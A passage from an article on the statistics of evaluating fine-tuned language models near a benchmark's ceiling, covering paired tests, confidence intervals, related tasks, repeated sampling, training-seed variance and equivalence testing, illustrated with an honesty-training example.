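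Near the ceiling, the number of tasks that pairing saves depends on how good the tuned model is. If tuning raises the pass rate from 95 to 97.5 percent and the tuned model still passes every task the baseline passed, we calculate that a paired design needs about 310 tasks and an unpaired one about 900. If the tuned model passes every task, pairing saves none, because the two models have no failures in common. Fisher's test, the usual exact test for unpaired results, gives a p-value of 0.059 for five failures in 100 against none in another 100, so it also requires a sixth failure to reach significance at the 0.05 level.

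In Kotawala's 40 comparisons between open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the paired formula always required fewer questions than the unpaired one, by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula assumes a paired analysis.

The more closely two models agree, the fewer questions are needed to detect a gap between them. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam with 12,032 questions, Kotawala compared neighbouring models among the top ten. Second and third place were 1.73 points apart, and 778 questions would have been enough to detect that gap. Fifth and sixth place were slightly further apart, at 1.88 points, but required 5,786 questions. The correlation between the two models' verdicts was 0.93 for the first pair and 0.45 for the second. A tuned model usually resembles its baseline closely, so most fine-tuning comparisons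 should be nearer to the first case.

### The resolution ratio

To make such calculations easy to report, Kotawala divides the number of tasks in a benchmark by the number needed to detect the observed gap with 80 percent power. This resolution ratio, $q$, can also be calculated from $z$, the observed difference in standard errors:

$$q = \frac{n}{n_{\text{needed}}} = \left(\frac{z}{2.8}\right)^2$$

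Kotawala calls a gap resolved if $q$ is at least 1. This is stricter than significance, because a result that just reaches the 5 percent level has a $q$ of about 0.49. By our calculation, a tuned model with a perfect score on the honesty set, with five gains and no losses, would have a $q$ of 0.67.

Of the 40 comparisons between open models, 11 were unresolved. These were all seven with gaps of 2 points or less and four of the ten with gaps of 2 to 5 points. Every comparison with a larger gap was resolved. On MMLU-Pro, four of the nine neighbouring pairs were unresolved despite the 12,032 questions, so even thousands of tasks may not be enough to resolve a small difference.

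For a single comparison, the ratio contains the same information as $z$. A ratio below 1 does not mean that two models are equally good or cancel a significant p-value. I think the ratio is mainly useful for planning, because a team can use it to estimate roughly how many times larger the set would have to be (about one and a half times for the honesty example).

### Where the normal approximation fails

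The 2.8 formula uses the normal approximation, which assumes that chance errors follow a bell curve. This introduces little error when planning the number of tasks near the ceiling (150 versus 157, and 778 versus 790). The approximation is much less reliable for judging a particular result with only a few changed verdicts.

If the tuned model gains four of 100 tasks and loses none, the improvement is 0.04 and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.04 \times 0.96/100}$, or about 0.0196. This gives a $z$ of 2.04, which is significant at the 5% level. But the exact test gives a p-value of 0.125 for the same result.

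This is compatible with the low false alarm rates that Fagerland and colleagues found for a similar approximation. When training makes no difference, a set often has fewer than four changed verdicts, and the method then cannot produce a false alarm. This offsets the excess false alarms from sets with exactly four. But a team that sees four changed verdicts knows it has one of those sets, so the one-in-eight figure is more relevant.

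Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using the bell-curve approximation for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred tasks. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the approximation for large samples.) They simulated 80,000 evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions, in which they knew the model's true accuracy. A 95 percent interval should contain the true accuracy 95 percent of the time, but intervals based on the bell curve contained it only 92.5 percent of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95 percent.

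Miller, by contrast, recommends the approximation for evaluations with a large number of questions. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as large. Kotawala tested five versions of the paired comparison on simulated sets of 500 questions, at accuracies of 50 to 90 percent, and all five had false alarm rates within 1.1 percentage points of the intended 5 percent. Bowyer and colleagues choose not to set a fixed cut-off, partly because it would depend on the case, and point out that the safer methods are just as easy to use.

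Near the ceiling, the number of failures is a better guide to whether the approximation holds than the number of tasks. A baseline that passes 99 percent of tasks fails only about five out of 500, the same number that a 95 percent baseline fails out of 100. "A few hundred" tasks may therefore still be too few.

### Intervals near 100 percent

A confidence interval gives the range of true pass rates compatible with an observed score. The usual interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable at the top of the scale. If a model passes all 100 tasks, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, even though the model might fail other tasks.

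The Wilson interval avoids this by checking each possible true pass rate separately. It calculates the standard error that this rate would imply and keeps the rate if the observed score is not too far from it. The exact interval, also named after Clopper and Pearson, does the same with binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. For scores on 100 tasks, the three methods give these 95 percent intervals (our own arithmetic):

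| Tasks passed | Usual interval | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 90.7–99.3% | 88.8–97.8% | 88.7–98.4% |
| 98 | 95.3–100.7% | 93.0–99.4% | 93.0–99.8% |
| 100 | 100–100% | 96.3–100% | 96.4–100% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one that starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely. They consider the exact interval too wide in practice. In their simulation, which covered all accuracies from 0 to 1, the usual interval contained the true rate 92.5 percent of the time, but it performs worse near the ceiling. At a true pass rate of 98 percent, we calculate that it contains that rate only 87 percent of the time, mainly because the model passes all 100 tasks in 13 percent of sets.

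The number of tasks needed also depends on where the baseline's true pass rate falls within its interval. If the honesty baseline's true rate is 97.8 percent instead of 95, detecting the improvement from a perfect tuned model with 80 percent power takes about 370 tasks. If it is 88.8 percent, about 70 are enough. A first run of 100 tasks therefore gives only a rough idea of how many more to write.

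After a perfect score, there is a simple approximation known as the rule of three. If a model fails none of $n$ independent tasks, one can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is below about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes all 100 tasks, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 percent at 95 percent confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this reasoning to tests that try to provoke harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper bound is 0.57 percent, and with 2,100 prompts it is 0.14 percent. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts would still have a 73.1 percent chance of giving none on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 percent takes 299 prompts with no failures.

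The difference between two high scores has a wide interval too. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how well models adapt to a user's state, models given one set of instructions had six safety failures in 72 cases, against one in 72 for the unmodified models. The difference is 6.9 points, with an interval of −0.6 to 15.7 points, calculated by combining two Wilson intervals. *PresenceBench* presents this as a lead for further research and does not claim that the instructions reduced safety.

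### Related tasks

The figures so far also assume that the tasks are independent. If several tasks reword one scenario or ask about the same text, each additional one adds less information.

Survey statisticians measure the cost with the design effect. For groups of $m$ tasks with a correlation $\rho$ between tasks in the same group, the required number of tasks goes up by a factor of about

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

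If a team writes five versions of every scenario and the correlation is 0.5, the factor is 3. The team then needs about 470 tasks instead of 157, spread over 94 scenarios.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested such predictions on GSM-Symbolic, which turns school arithmetic problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers. When a small mathematics model answered 100 problems from 100 different templates, its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

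Writing more versions of the same templates hardly helps. Going from five to ten problems per template would lower the standard deviation by only about 2 percent. Correcting the interval afterward is difficult with only ten templates, because so few contain little information about how much templates differ. Qiu got better results by estimating the correlation beforehand from other data.

The effect is weaker when the groups are more varied. On SWE-bench Verified, where models try to fix bugs in 12 software projects, 40 tasks from two projects were about as informative as 26 tasks drawn at random. Miller found a similar range for reading and mathematics tests, with allowing for groups making the standard error 1.1 times as large on one test and three times as large on another.

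For fine-tuning, the relevant correlation is between the changes from baseline to tuned model, not between the scores themselves. When Kotawala estimated it for MMLU-Pro by grouping the questions into their 14 subjects, the number of unresolved pairs rose from four to six of nine. The estimated number of questions needed to resolve one 6.6-point gap rose from 432 to 13,621, because the gap came mainly from certain subjects. The correlation was only 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject, that was enough to cause this increase. Honesty training could produce the same pattern if it fixes one kind of dishonesty and leaves the others unchanged.

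### Several comparisons at once

A team that measures ten behaviours, as Chen and colleagues did, has ten chances of a false positive. If the training does nothing and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level can be as high as 40 percent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. Holm's method uses the same threshold for the smallest p-value, then relaxes it step by step for the larger ones.

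Both methods make the ceiling problem worse. With ten comparisons, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.005, and a behaviour without losses needs nine gains instead of six to reach significance. If the baseline passes 95 percent of tasks and the tuned model passes every task, the evaluation then needs about 226 tasks per behaviour for 80 percent power, up from 157 (our arithmetic).

*Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) compares models before and after fine-tuning on Bangladeshi law exams. It reports 36 comparisons of 100 questions each and applies Holm's method across them. For any comparison to be significant, the smallest p-value must be below 0.0014, which requires the tuned model to pass at least eleven questions that the baseline failed. If the baseline passed 90 of the 100 questions, even a perfect tuned model could gain only ten, so the comparison could not reach that threshold.

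Larger families of comparisons require even more observations. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, compared 37 models with one another. With 100 observations, the minimum detectable effect for one comparison was 0.28 standard deviations, as the 2.8 formula gives. After correction for all the pairs, it was 0.48, so detecting an effect of 0.28 would take almost three times as many observations. In *PresenceBench*, the p-value for the safety failures was 0.116 before correction and 0.579 after.

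The number of tasks needed depends on which comparisons a team counts as one family. Kotawala fixed the families before looking at any p-values. Correcting for all 40 comparisons between the open models roughly doubled the number of questions needed and raised the number of unresolved comparisons from 11 to 14. A team with one main behaviour can name it in advance and test it at the full 5 percent level if it presents the other results as exploratory.

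## What repeated samples per task can and cannot add

Two baselines can both score 95 percent on 100 tasks for different reasons. One might have a 95 percent chance of passing on every task each time it answers, while the other always passes the same 95 tasks and always fails the other five. A team with only one answer per task could not distinguish them.

Suppose the team draws ten answers per task (K = 10). The inconsistent baseline fails about 50 of the 1,000 answers, spread over about 40 tasks, and each answer is new evidence about how often the model fails. The consistent baseline also fails 50 answers, but it does so by failing the same five tasks all ten times. For this baseline, the nine extra answers per task show that the failures are stable but add nothing else.

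### The variance of the mean score

Chance affects a mean score through the choice of tasks and through the model's answers to them.

Let $p_i$ be the model's true pass rate on task $i$. The average of K answers to that task varies around $p_i$ with variance $p_i(1-p_i)/K$. The pass rates themselves vary from task to task, with a variance of $\tau^2$. The two variances add up, and averaging over $n$ independent tasks divides the sum by $n$:

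$$\text{Var}(\text{mean score}) = \frac{\tau^2 + \overline{p_i(1-p_i)}/K}{n}$$

The bar stands for the average over tasks. Miller gives this formula for language model evaluations, and Milletarì and Kundu derive it for AI agents in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026). K divides only the second term, so more answers per task cannot reduce the variance below $\tau^2/n$.

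For the two baselines, the formula gives (our own arithmetic):

| Baseline | Variance between tasks | Variance within tasks | Standard error, K = 1 | Standard error, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 0 | 0.0475 | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| Consistent | 0.0475 | 0 | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |

Now compare the inconsistent baseline with a tuned model that passes 99 percent of the time on every task. The standard error of the difference is

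$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.99 \times 0.01}{100\,K}}$$

which is 0.024 for one answer per task and 0.0076 for ten. The true improvement of 4 points goes from 1.7 standard errors to 5.3. With one answer per task, the exact McNemar test would detect it only about 20 percent of the time. With ten, a test on the task averages would almost never miss it.

For the consistent baseline, more samples do not change the result. If the tuned model passes every task every time, it has five gains and no losses, and the p-value is 0.0625 at any K. A team that counted all 1,000 pairs of answers as separate tasks would find 50 gains and a p-value of about 2 in a quadrillion. Miller warns against this pooling because answers to the same task are not independent. The safe procedure is to average the answers to each task, then compare the averages.

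Milletarì and Kundu point out that, with enough answers, a model's mean score on a given set of tasks can be estimated to any desired precision. But uncertainty about its score on other tasks of the same kind will remain, however many answers are collected on the original set.

Real evaluations usually fall between the two extremes. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one model five times on 32 test points. The model passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time and varied on the other 16. Five passes in five runs do not establish that the model will always pass a test point, since a true pass rate of 55 percent would produce the same result about one time in twenty (our own arithmetic).

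A team can estimate both variances from a pilot with at least two answers per task. If $\hat p_i$ is the observed pass rate on task $i$, the variance within tasks is the average of

$$\frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$$

Subtracting that average, divided by K, from the variance of the observed pass rates gives the variance between tasks. Without the subtraction, a team would overestimate the differences between tasks, because even equally hard tasks get different observed rates by chance.

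### Miller's resampling example

Miller works through a case with 198 questions, a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. Sampling each model ten times per question instead of once cuts the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

The example assumes that pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, which gives an average variance within questions of 1/6 for each model. It also assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' pass rates and a variance of 1/9 for the true differences between them. Even if the variance within questions were zero, the minimum detectable effect would still be 6.6 points, so the first ten answers per question achieve most of the possible reduction.

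The example seems to contain a small error, though it doesn't change the lesson. The difference between two evenly spread pass rates with a correlation of 0.5 has a variance of 1/12, not 1/9. By our arithmetic, the correct figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points, and Miller's requirement for a 3-point difference falls from 969 questions to about 727.

Miller assumed the variances behind this reduction and did not measure them, although Jarmak (2026) calls the reduction "one empirical result" in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. Miller also assumed evenly spread pass rates, which average 50 percent, far from the ceiling. Such a set contains many tasks that the model passes on some attempts and fails on others, and repeated answers help most on those tasks. On a set with a 95 percent baseline, the benefit could be larger or zero, as the inconsistent and consistent baselines show.

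### How much of the noise comes from the answers

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much a score varies when the same evaluation is repeated. They ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst of each agent's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of tasks on average with one of the two agent frameworks, and its score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across evaluations. By our arithmetic, this variation between runs makes up about half of the total variance for a score of this size, and the choice of tasks accounts for the other half. For the stronger Devstral-2, which scored 63.5 percent, variation between runs accounts for only about a quarter.

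Those figures are for single scores. When two models take the same test, the effects of question difficulty that they share cancel out of the difference between their scores, so variation in their answers makes up a larger part of the remaining noise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models and found that noise from the answers usually exceeded noise from the choice of questions. On MATH-500, the standard error due to the questions was typically less than half of the standard error due to the answers. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (saved model state), it was about a sixth. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing the two models question by question and averaging over many answers lowered the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

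*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) seems to contradict this, but the two findings can both be true. In its study of the MMLU exam, differences between questions made up about 80 percent of the variance, so adding questions was the first priority. However, the study estimated a model's score, not a difference between two models, and its design already averaged over eight repetitions and four wordings.

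Wang's results are encouraging for evaluating fine-tuned models, since a tuned model and its baseline are closely related. But the results all come from tests that score whether answers are correct, and Wang leaves open whether they apply to other evaluations. Training that fixes only one kind of dishonesty would produce large differences between tasks, as with the consistent baseline.

Repeated samples also help protect against flukes. Jarmak compared two configurations of a coding tool on five tasks, and one led by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the lead came from a single task, where the difference was 0.300. After three runs per configuration, the lead was 0.0035 and the difference on that task was zero.

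Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the noise, because this changes the behaviour under study. If passing is always the most likely outcome for the inconsistent baseline, it could pass all 100 tasks at temperature zero, and the evaluation would miss the failures that users would see one time in twenty. Lower temperatures can also turn variation within tasks into variation between tasks, which resampling cannot reduce. Wang saw this on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Noise from the answers dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and noise from the questions at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

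### Thirteen runs of 36 tasks

In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, Lamberti (2026) tested whether AI models edit programs better when each review comment quotes the line it refers to. Seven models each worked on 36 tasks 13 times with the quoted lines and 13 times without them, which gave 468 pairs of runs per model.

Lamberti had used a pilot to work out how many pairs the study needed, treating them all as independent. They were far from it. For one model, Qwen3-Coder, the correlation between repeated differences on the same task was 0.95. The design effect, the same correction that applies to related tasks, is then

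$$1 + (13-1) \times 0.95 = 12.4$$

Dividing 468 by 12.4 leaves the equivalent of about 38 independent pairs, barely more than the 36 that a single run would have provided. Qwen3-Coder resembled the consistent baseline. Quoted comments made no difference on the small files, but on one group of large files they raised the share of correct runs by 83 points. Llama 3.1 was much less predictable, with a correlation of 0.11, and its 468 pairs were worth about 195. (We calculated the equivalents for both models.)

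Lamberti therefore replaced the first analysis, which treated runs as the unit of analysis, with one that averages the 13 runs and compares tasks. Lamberti concludes that the study's power "rests on the 36 tasks" and that only more tasks would raise it. The smallest detectable effects on correctness ranged from about 3 to 21 points, depending on the model.

The study had only six tasks for each file size, so no comparison within one size could have a p-value below 0.031, the value for six gains and no losses. Repeating the tasks 13 times did not lower this limit. Claude Opus was correct in all 936 of its runs, so its results cannot show whether quoted comments improve correctness.

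### Scoring K answers as one verdict

The mean pass rate is one of several ways to score K answers to a task. An evaluator can also pass the task if any answer passes, if most do, or only if all do. Researchers often write the any-of-K rule as pass@k and the all-of-K rule as pass^k. For the inconsistent baseline and a tuned model at 99 percent, the expected scores with ten answers are (our own arithmetic):

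| Rule | Baseline | Tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pass rate | 95.0% | 99.0% | 4.0 points |
| Any of 10 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 points |
| Majority of 10 | 99.99% | 100.0% | 0.01 points |
| All of 10 | 59.9% | 90.4% | 30.6 points |

The any-of-10 and majority rules remove what little headroom there was. The all-of-10 rule seems to add headroom, since it turns pass rates of 95 and 99 percent into 60 and 90 percent.

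The 30-point difference under the all-of-10 rule is no stronger evidence than the 4-point difference in mean pass rate, because both summarise the same answers. On 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference rises from 0.76 to 5.7 points, so the improvement is about 5.3 standard errors under either rule. The all-of-10 rule also discards some information, since it counts a task with one failed answer the same as a task with ten. Sampling ten answers per task instead of one adds evidence, and the mean pass rate benefits from it just as much.

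The all-of-K score is still worth reporting. It shows that a 95 percent pass rate per answer means a 40 percent chance of at least one failure in ten attempts, which few readers would see at once. The all-of-K score is the number that matters if a model will face the same situation many times and one lie does serious harm. It also gives each task a single pass or fail, so a team can use McNemar's test with an expected error budget of 40 tasks instead of five.

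An all-of-K score means little without K, because the same inconsistent baseline scores 77 percent at K = 5 and 36 percent at K = 20. The consistent baseline scores 95 percent under all four rules, so changing the rule gives it no more headroom.

When there are more answers than the rule needs, evaluators can average over all the subsets. If $c$ of $m$ answers to a task pass, the estimated chance that $k$ answers all pass is

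$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

For a task with nine passes out of ten, the all-of-5 estimate is 0.5, because half of the possible sets of five include the failure. Bjarnason and colleagues used this method for DeepSWE-preview. The model solved 34.4 percent of tasks on a typical attempt, 52.9 percent in at least one of five attempts and 15.5 percent in all five. If every task had the same 34.4 percent chance of success, we calculate that it would solve 88 percent in at least one of five attempts and 0.5 percent in all five. The tasks must therefore differ widely in difficulty, which a team could not have learned from the mean alone.

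The choice of rule can change which agent ranks first. *Bank-World* (2026) gave AI agents eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. The Opus agent succeeded in all eight attempts on six tasks, the Grok agent on one and the Gemini agent on none. But Opus also had the most tasks it never completed, so it scored lowest under the any-of-8 rule, with 68 percent against 80 for Grok and 76 for Gemini. A team should choose the rule, like the test, before it sees the results.

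### Variation between training runs

All the answers so far come from one tuned model. Fine-tuning again with the same data and settings but a different random seed gives a somewhat different model, because the seed determines the order of the training examples and often the starting values of newly added parameters.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much the training seed affects a behavioural evaluation. They fine-tuned two small models on two harmless datasets, with five seeds for each combination, and counted how many of 440 harmful requests each resulting model fulfilled. The widest spread among many comparisons was for a version of Llama, which fulfilled between 73 and 82 percent, depending on the seed. That spread appears to include random variation in the answers, but by our own arithmetic such variation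 alone would typically spread five scores over less than 5 percentage points. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful with every seed, so a single run would have shown the right direction of change but given an unreliable estimate of its size.

*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found similar variation in accuracy on language-understanding tests. Across five seeds, the variance was highest on RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. It was 18.22, a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. No seed was consistently better than the others.

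Adding tasks does not average out noise from the training seed. Chance in the answers affects each task separately, but a training seed produces one model that answers every task, so an unlucky seed can lower the whole score. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. On one set of factual questions, the differences were statistically significant more often than chance in the questions and answers would explain, but on another benchmark they were significant less often. Jarmak cites an older study by Reimers and Gurevych (2018), who compared single scores from two identical systems and found "significant" differences in up to 26 percent of comparisons.

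A team that claims its training method makes models more honest needs several training runs with different seeds, because the claim covers models it has not yet trained. One run is enough if the team only wants to know whether a particular tuned model is more honest than its baseline. Repeated runs are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes. That study used three seeds to check whether the biases it measured were stable.

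With only three runs, the estimate of the variation between runs is very uncertain, so an improvement judged by that estimate has to be 4.3 standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of 1.96. With five runs, the threshold is 2.8.

### Dividing a fixed budget

All these sources of noise fit into one formula. Suppose a team fine-tunes the model $R$ times and evaluates every version on the same $n$ tasks, with $K_0$ answers per task from the baseline and $K_1$ from each tuned model. Extending Miller's formula, we get

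$$\text{Var}(\text{improvement}) = \frac{\sigma_S^2}{R} + \frac{\omega^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_0^2}{nK_0} + \frac{\sigma_1^2}{nK_1R}$$

Here $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance between training runs and $\omega^2$ is the variance of the true improvement from task to task. The other two are the average variances within tasks for the baseline and the tuned models. (The formula leaves out the possibility that different seeds help on different tasks, which would add a term divided by $nR$.)

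The last two terms, which measure answer noise, depend only on the total number of answers from the baseline and from the tuned models, not on how those answers are spread across tasks. More tasks and more training runs reduce the other two terms. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a single model. When new prompts are freely available, the best design is one response per prompt and as many prompts as possible.

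As an illustration, assume a standard deviation of 1 point between training runs, an $\omega^2$ of 0.015, and variances within tasks of 0.03 for the baseline and 0.007 for the tuned models. Each of these designs uses 1,000 answers from the baseline and 1,000 from tuned models (our own arithmetic):

| Tasks | Training runs | Answers per task from each tuned model | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
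| 100 | 1 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 5 | 1 | 1.1 |

Ten answers per task from one tuned model is the worst of the four designs, though it is probably the easiest to run.

Good tasks are not free, however. Somebody has to write them and check the grading rule. If a new task costs $c_T$ and one more answer from each model costs $c_A$, the variance for a given budget is lowest at about

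$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_T}{c_A} \times \frac{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2}{\omega^2}}$$

With the variances above, the best number of answers per task is about 16 if a task costs as much as 100 pairs of answers, about five if it costs as much as ten pairs, and one or two if it costs no more than one pair. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) studies the same trade-off for models that grade other models and also finds that the best split depends on the variances, so a team has to measure them first.

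This suggests the following order for spending a budget:

1. Decide whether the claim is about one tuned model or about the training method. A claim about the method needs at least three training runs, and preferably five, before any money goes into repeated answers.
2. Run a pilot with about five answers per task on a few dozen tasks, and estimate the variances within and between tasks.
3. If suitable tasks are already available, use as many as possible with one answer each. If the team has to write them, use the formula for K.
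4. Stop adding answers when the variance within tasks, divided by K, is small compared with the variance of the improvement between tasks. From then on, only new tasks or new training runs will help.

When the tasks are fixed, a team can also sample some tasks more than others. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, suggests a small first round on every task, then more samples for those with the most varied results. Near the ceiling, the first round can easily mislead. The inconsistent baseline would pass all of its first five samples on 77 percent of the tasks, and the rule would then give those tasks no more samples, even though the model is as likely to fail them as the others. Every task should therefore get some samples in the second round too.

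## What a flat result shows, and how to compare gains from different baselines

Suppose the tuned honesty model passes 96 of the 100 held-out tasks, with two gains and one loss against a baseline of 95. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 1. The team would probably report "no improvement", which readers could take to mean any of three things:

1. The training had no effect.
2. Any effect is smaller than a stated bound.
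3. The test could not have shown an effect.

No experiment can establish that the training had no effect at all, because an effect of a hundredth of a point would produce the same counts. An experiment can in principle bound the effect, but here the bound would be loose. The usual 95 percent interval for the improvement runs from −2.4 to 4.4 points (our calculation, which is approximate because only three verdicts changed), and that includes most of the 5 points of headroom. The baseline failed only five tasks, so even perfect tuning would have missed significance on the exact test, and the team should report that its test could not have shown an improvement.

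### Equivalence tests

The null hypothesis of an ordinary significance test is that two models are equal, whereas that of an equivalence test is that they differ by at least some margin $m$. A significant result in an equivalence test is therefore evidence that the difference is smaller than $m$. The usual procedure, known as TOST, uses two one-sided tests, one for whether the tuned model is less than $m$ better than the baseline and one for whether it is less than $m$ worse. Both must be significant at the 5 percent level, which is the same as requiring the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between $-m$ and $+m$.

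A large p-value on an ordinary test is no substitute for an equivalence test such as TOST. *MoE-Sieve* (2026) studied models built from many specialised sub-networks and compared adapting all of the sub-networks with adapting only the busiest quarter. For one model, trained with eight seeds, the average difference was −0.08 points on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K and 0.30 points on Spider, a test of writing database queries. The ordinary test gave almost the same p-value for both, 0.753 and 0.771. But TOST established equivalence within 1 point on GSM8K and not even within 2 points on Spider, where the 95 percent interval for the difference ran from −2.04 to 2.64.

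A difference can also be statistically significant and still lie within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), which tested models on logic puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the two languages for four of 12 models. The differences were at most 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points.

The team has to choose the margin before seeing the results and needs a reason for it. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale of translation quality. That was about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and less than the typical disagreement between human raters.

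Near the ceiling, the margin must also be well below the headroom. With the 10-point margin from *NOLLI*, a baseline of 95 percent and a tuned model that never fails would count as equivalent, although the training had removed every failure. A margin of 1 point, a fifth of the headroom, would be more sensible for the honesty set, but it takes far more tasks. If $d$ is the share of discordant pairs and the true difference is zero, *Certifying Compressed Language Models* gives the required number as

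$$n = \left(\frac{2.49\,\sqrt{d}}{m}\right)^2$$

For the MMLU exam, with a typical 14 percent of pairs discordant, this comes to 2,164 questions for a margin of 2 points and 8,656 for 1 point, because halving the margin quadruples the number.

These figures seem too low. The formula is meant to give 80 percent power, but both one-sided tests have to succeed, and by our calculation both succeed only about 60 percent of the time. To reach 80 percent power, the factor should be 2.93 instead of 2.49, which raises the number of questions by 38 percent. With 3 percent discordant pairs, as in the honesty example, a team would need about 640 tasks for a margin of 2 points and about 2,600 for 1 point.

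Few claims of equivalence meet this standard. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* audited 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none of them stated a margin in advance. Identical scores are also weak evidence of equivalence. In 145 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as its baseline, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

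### Non-inferiority tests

A non-inferiority test is the part of an equivalence test that checks for a decline. It tests whether the tuned model is worse than the baseline by no more than the margin, and it succeeds if the lower end of the 90 percent interval lies above $-m$. It suits abilities that the training should preserve, where an improvement would do no harm. Since only one test has to succeed, the factor of 2.49 is correct here. With 3 percent discordant pairs and a margin of 2 points, the test needs about 460 tasks.

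Chen and colleagues used a more lenient rule to protect general abilities, rejecting a method if the tuned model's 95 percent interval on any of three ability tests fell entirely below the baseline's. One of the tests, IFEval, measures how well a model follows instructions, using 200 prompts. All ten winning methods lowered the IFEval score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, yet all ten passed. The researchers acknowledge that the rule catches only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so a method that passes has avoided a collapse but may still have weakened the model's abilities.

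The comparison is lenient partly because it checks whether two separate intervals overlap. Intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the difference is about 1.4 times what an ordinary unpaired test requires. By our calculation, an ordinary test would have flagged drops of about 8 to 9 points, including all five of the large ones. Those methods would also have failed a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin.

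The choice of rule also affects what a team gains from a small ability test. Fewer prompts give wider intervals, which make it easier for a harmful method to pass under the rule that Chen and colleagues used but harder in a non-inferiority test.

### Why a high baseline can still reveal harm

On the honesty set, only five tasks can improve, but 95 can get worse. If tuning breaks six tasks and fixes none, the decline is significant (p = 0.031). With 100 tasks, the minimum detectable effect is about 7.8 points in either direction, but the score can rise by at most five. A flat result is therefore reasonable evidence against a large decline but gives almost no information about improvement.

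The number of losses determines how large a decline remains possible. If the tuned model still passes all 95 tasks, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that tuning breaks fewer than about 3.2 percent of such tasks. With two losses, the bound rises to about 6.5 percent (our own arithmetic). A team that had set a non-inferiority margin of 5 points could claim non-inferiority with no losses but not with two.

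The total score can hide harm when gains offset losses. If tuning fixes all five failures and breaks five other tasks, the score stays at 95, even though the model now lies in five situations where it used to be honest. With five gains, the exact test would show a significant decline only if there were at least 15 losses. The team should report gains and losses separately and read the transcripts of the tasks that the model newly fails.

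### Points, odds and failure rates

A rise from 95 to 99 percent and one from 50 to 54 percent are both four points. On most other scales, they are far apart (our own arithmetic):

| Measure | 50% to 54% | 95% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 4 | 4 |
| Relative rise in the pass rate | 8% | 4.2% |
| Relative fall in the failure rate | 8% | 80% |
| Odds ratio | 1.17 | 5.2 |

Odds are the pass rate divided by the failure rate. A model that passes 95 percent of tasks has odds of 19 to 1, and one that passes 99 percent has odds of 99 to 1. The odds ratio is the second figure divided by the first, or 5.2. A model that started at 50 percent would have to reach 84 percent for the same odds ratio.

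The best scale depends on how the result will be used. Percentage points give the number of additional good answers per hundred, which helps a company estimate how many users will notice. The proportional fall in the failure rate is more relevant if each failure does serious harm, since a model that lies in 1 percent of cases instead of 5 does a fifth of the damage. Odds are useful for comparing models with different baselines if training shifts an underlying tendency by a similar amount in each model. The same shift would then change the score by more percentage points in the middle of the scale than near the top.

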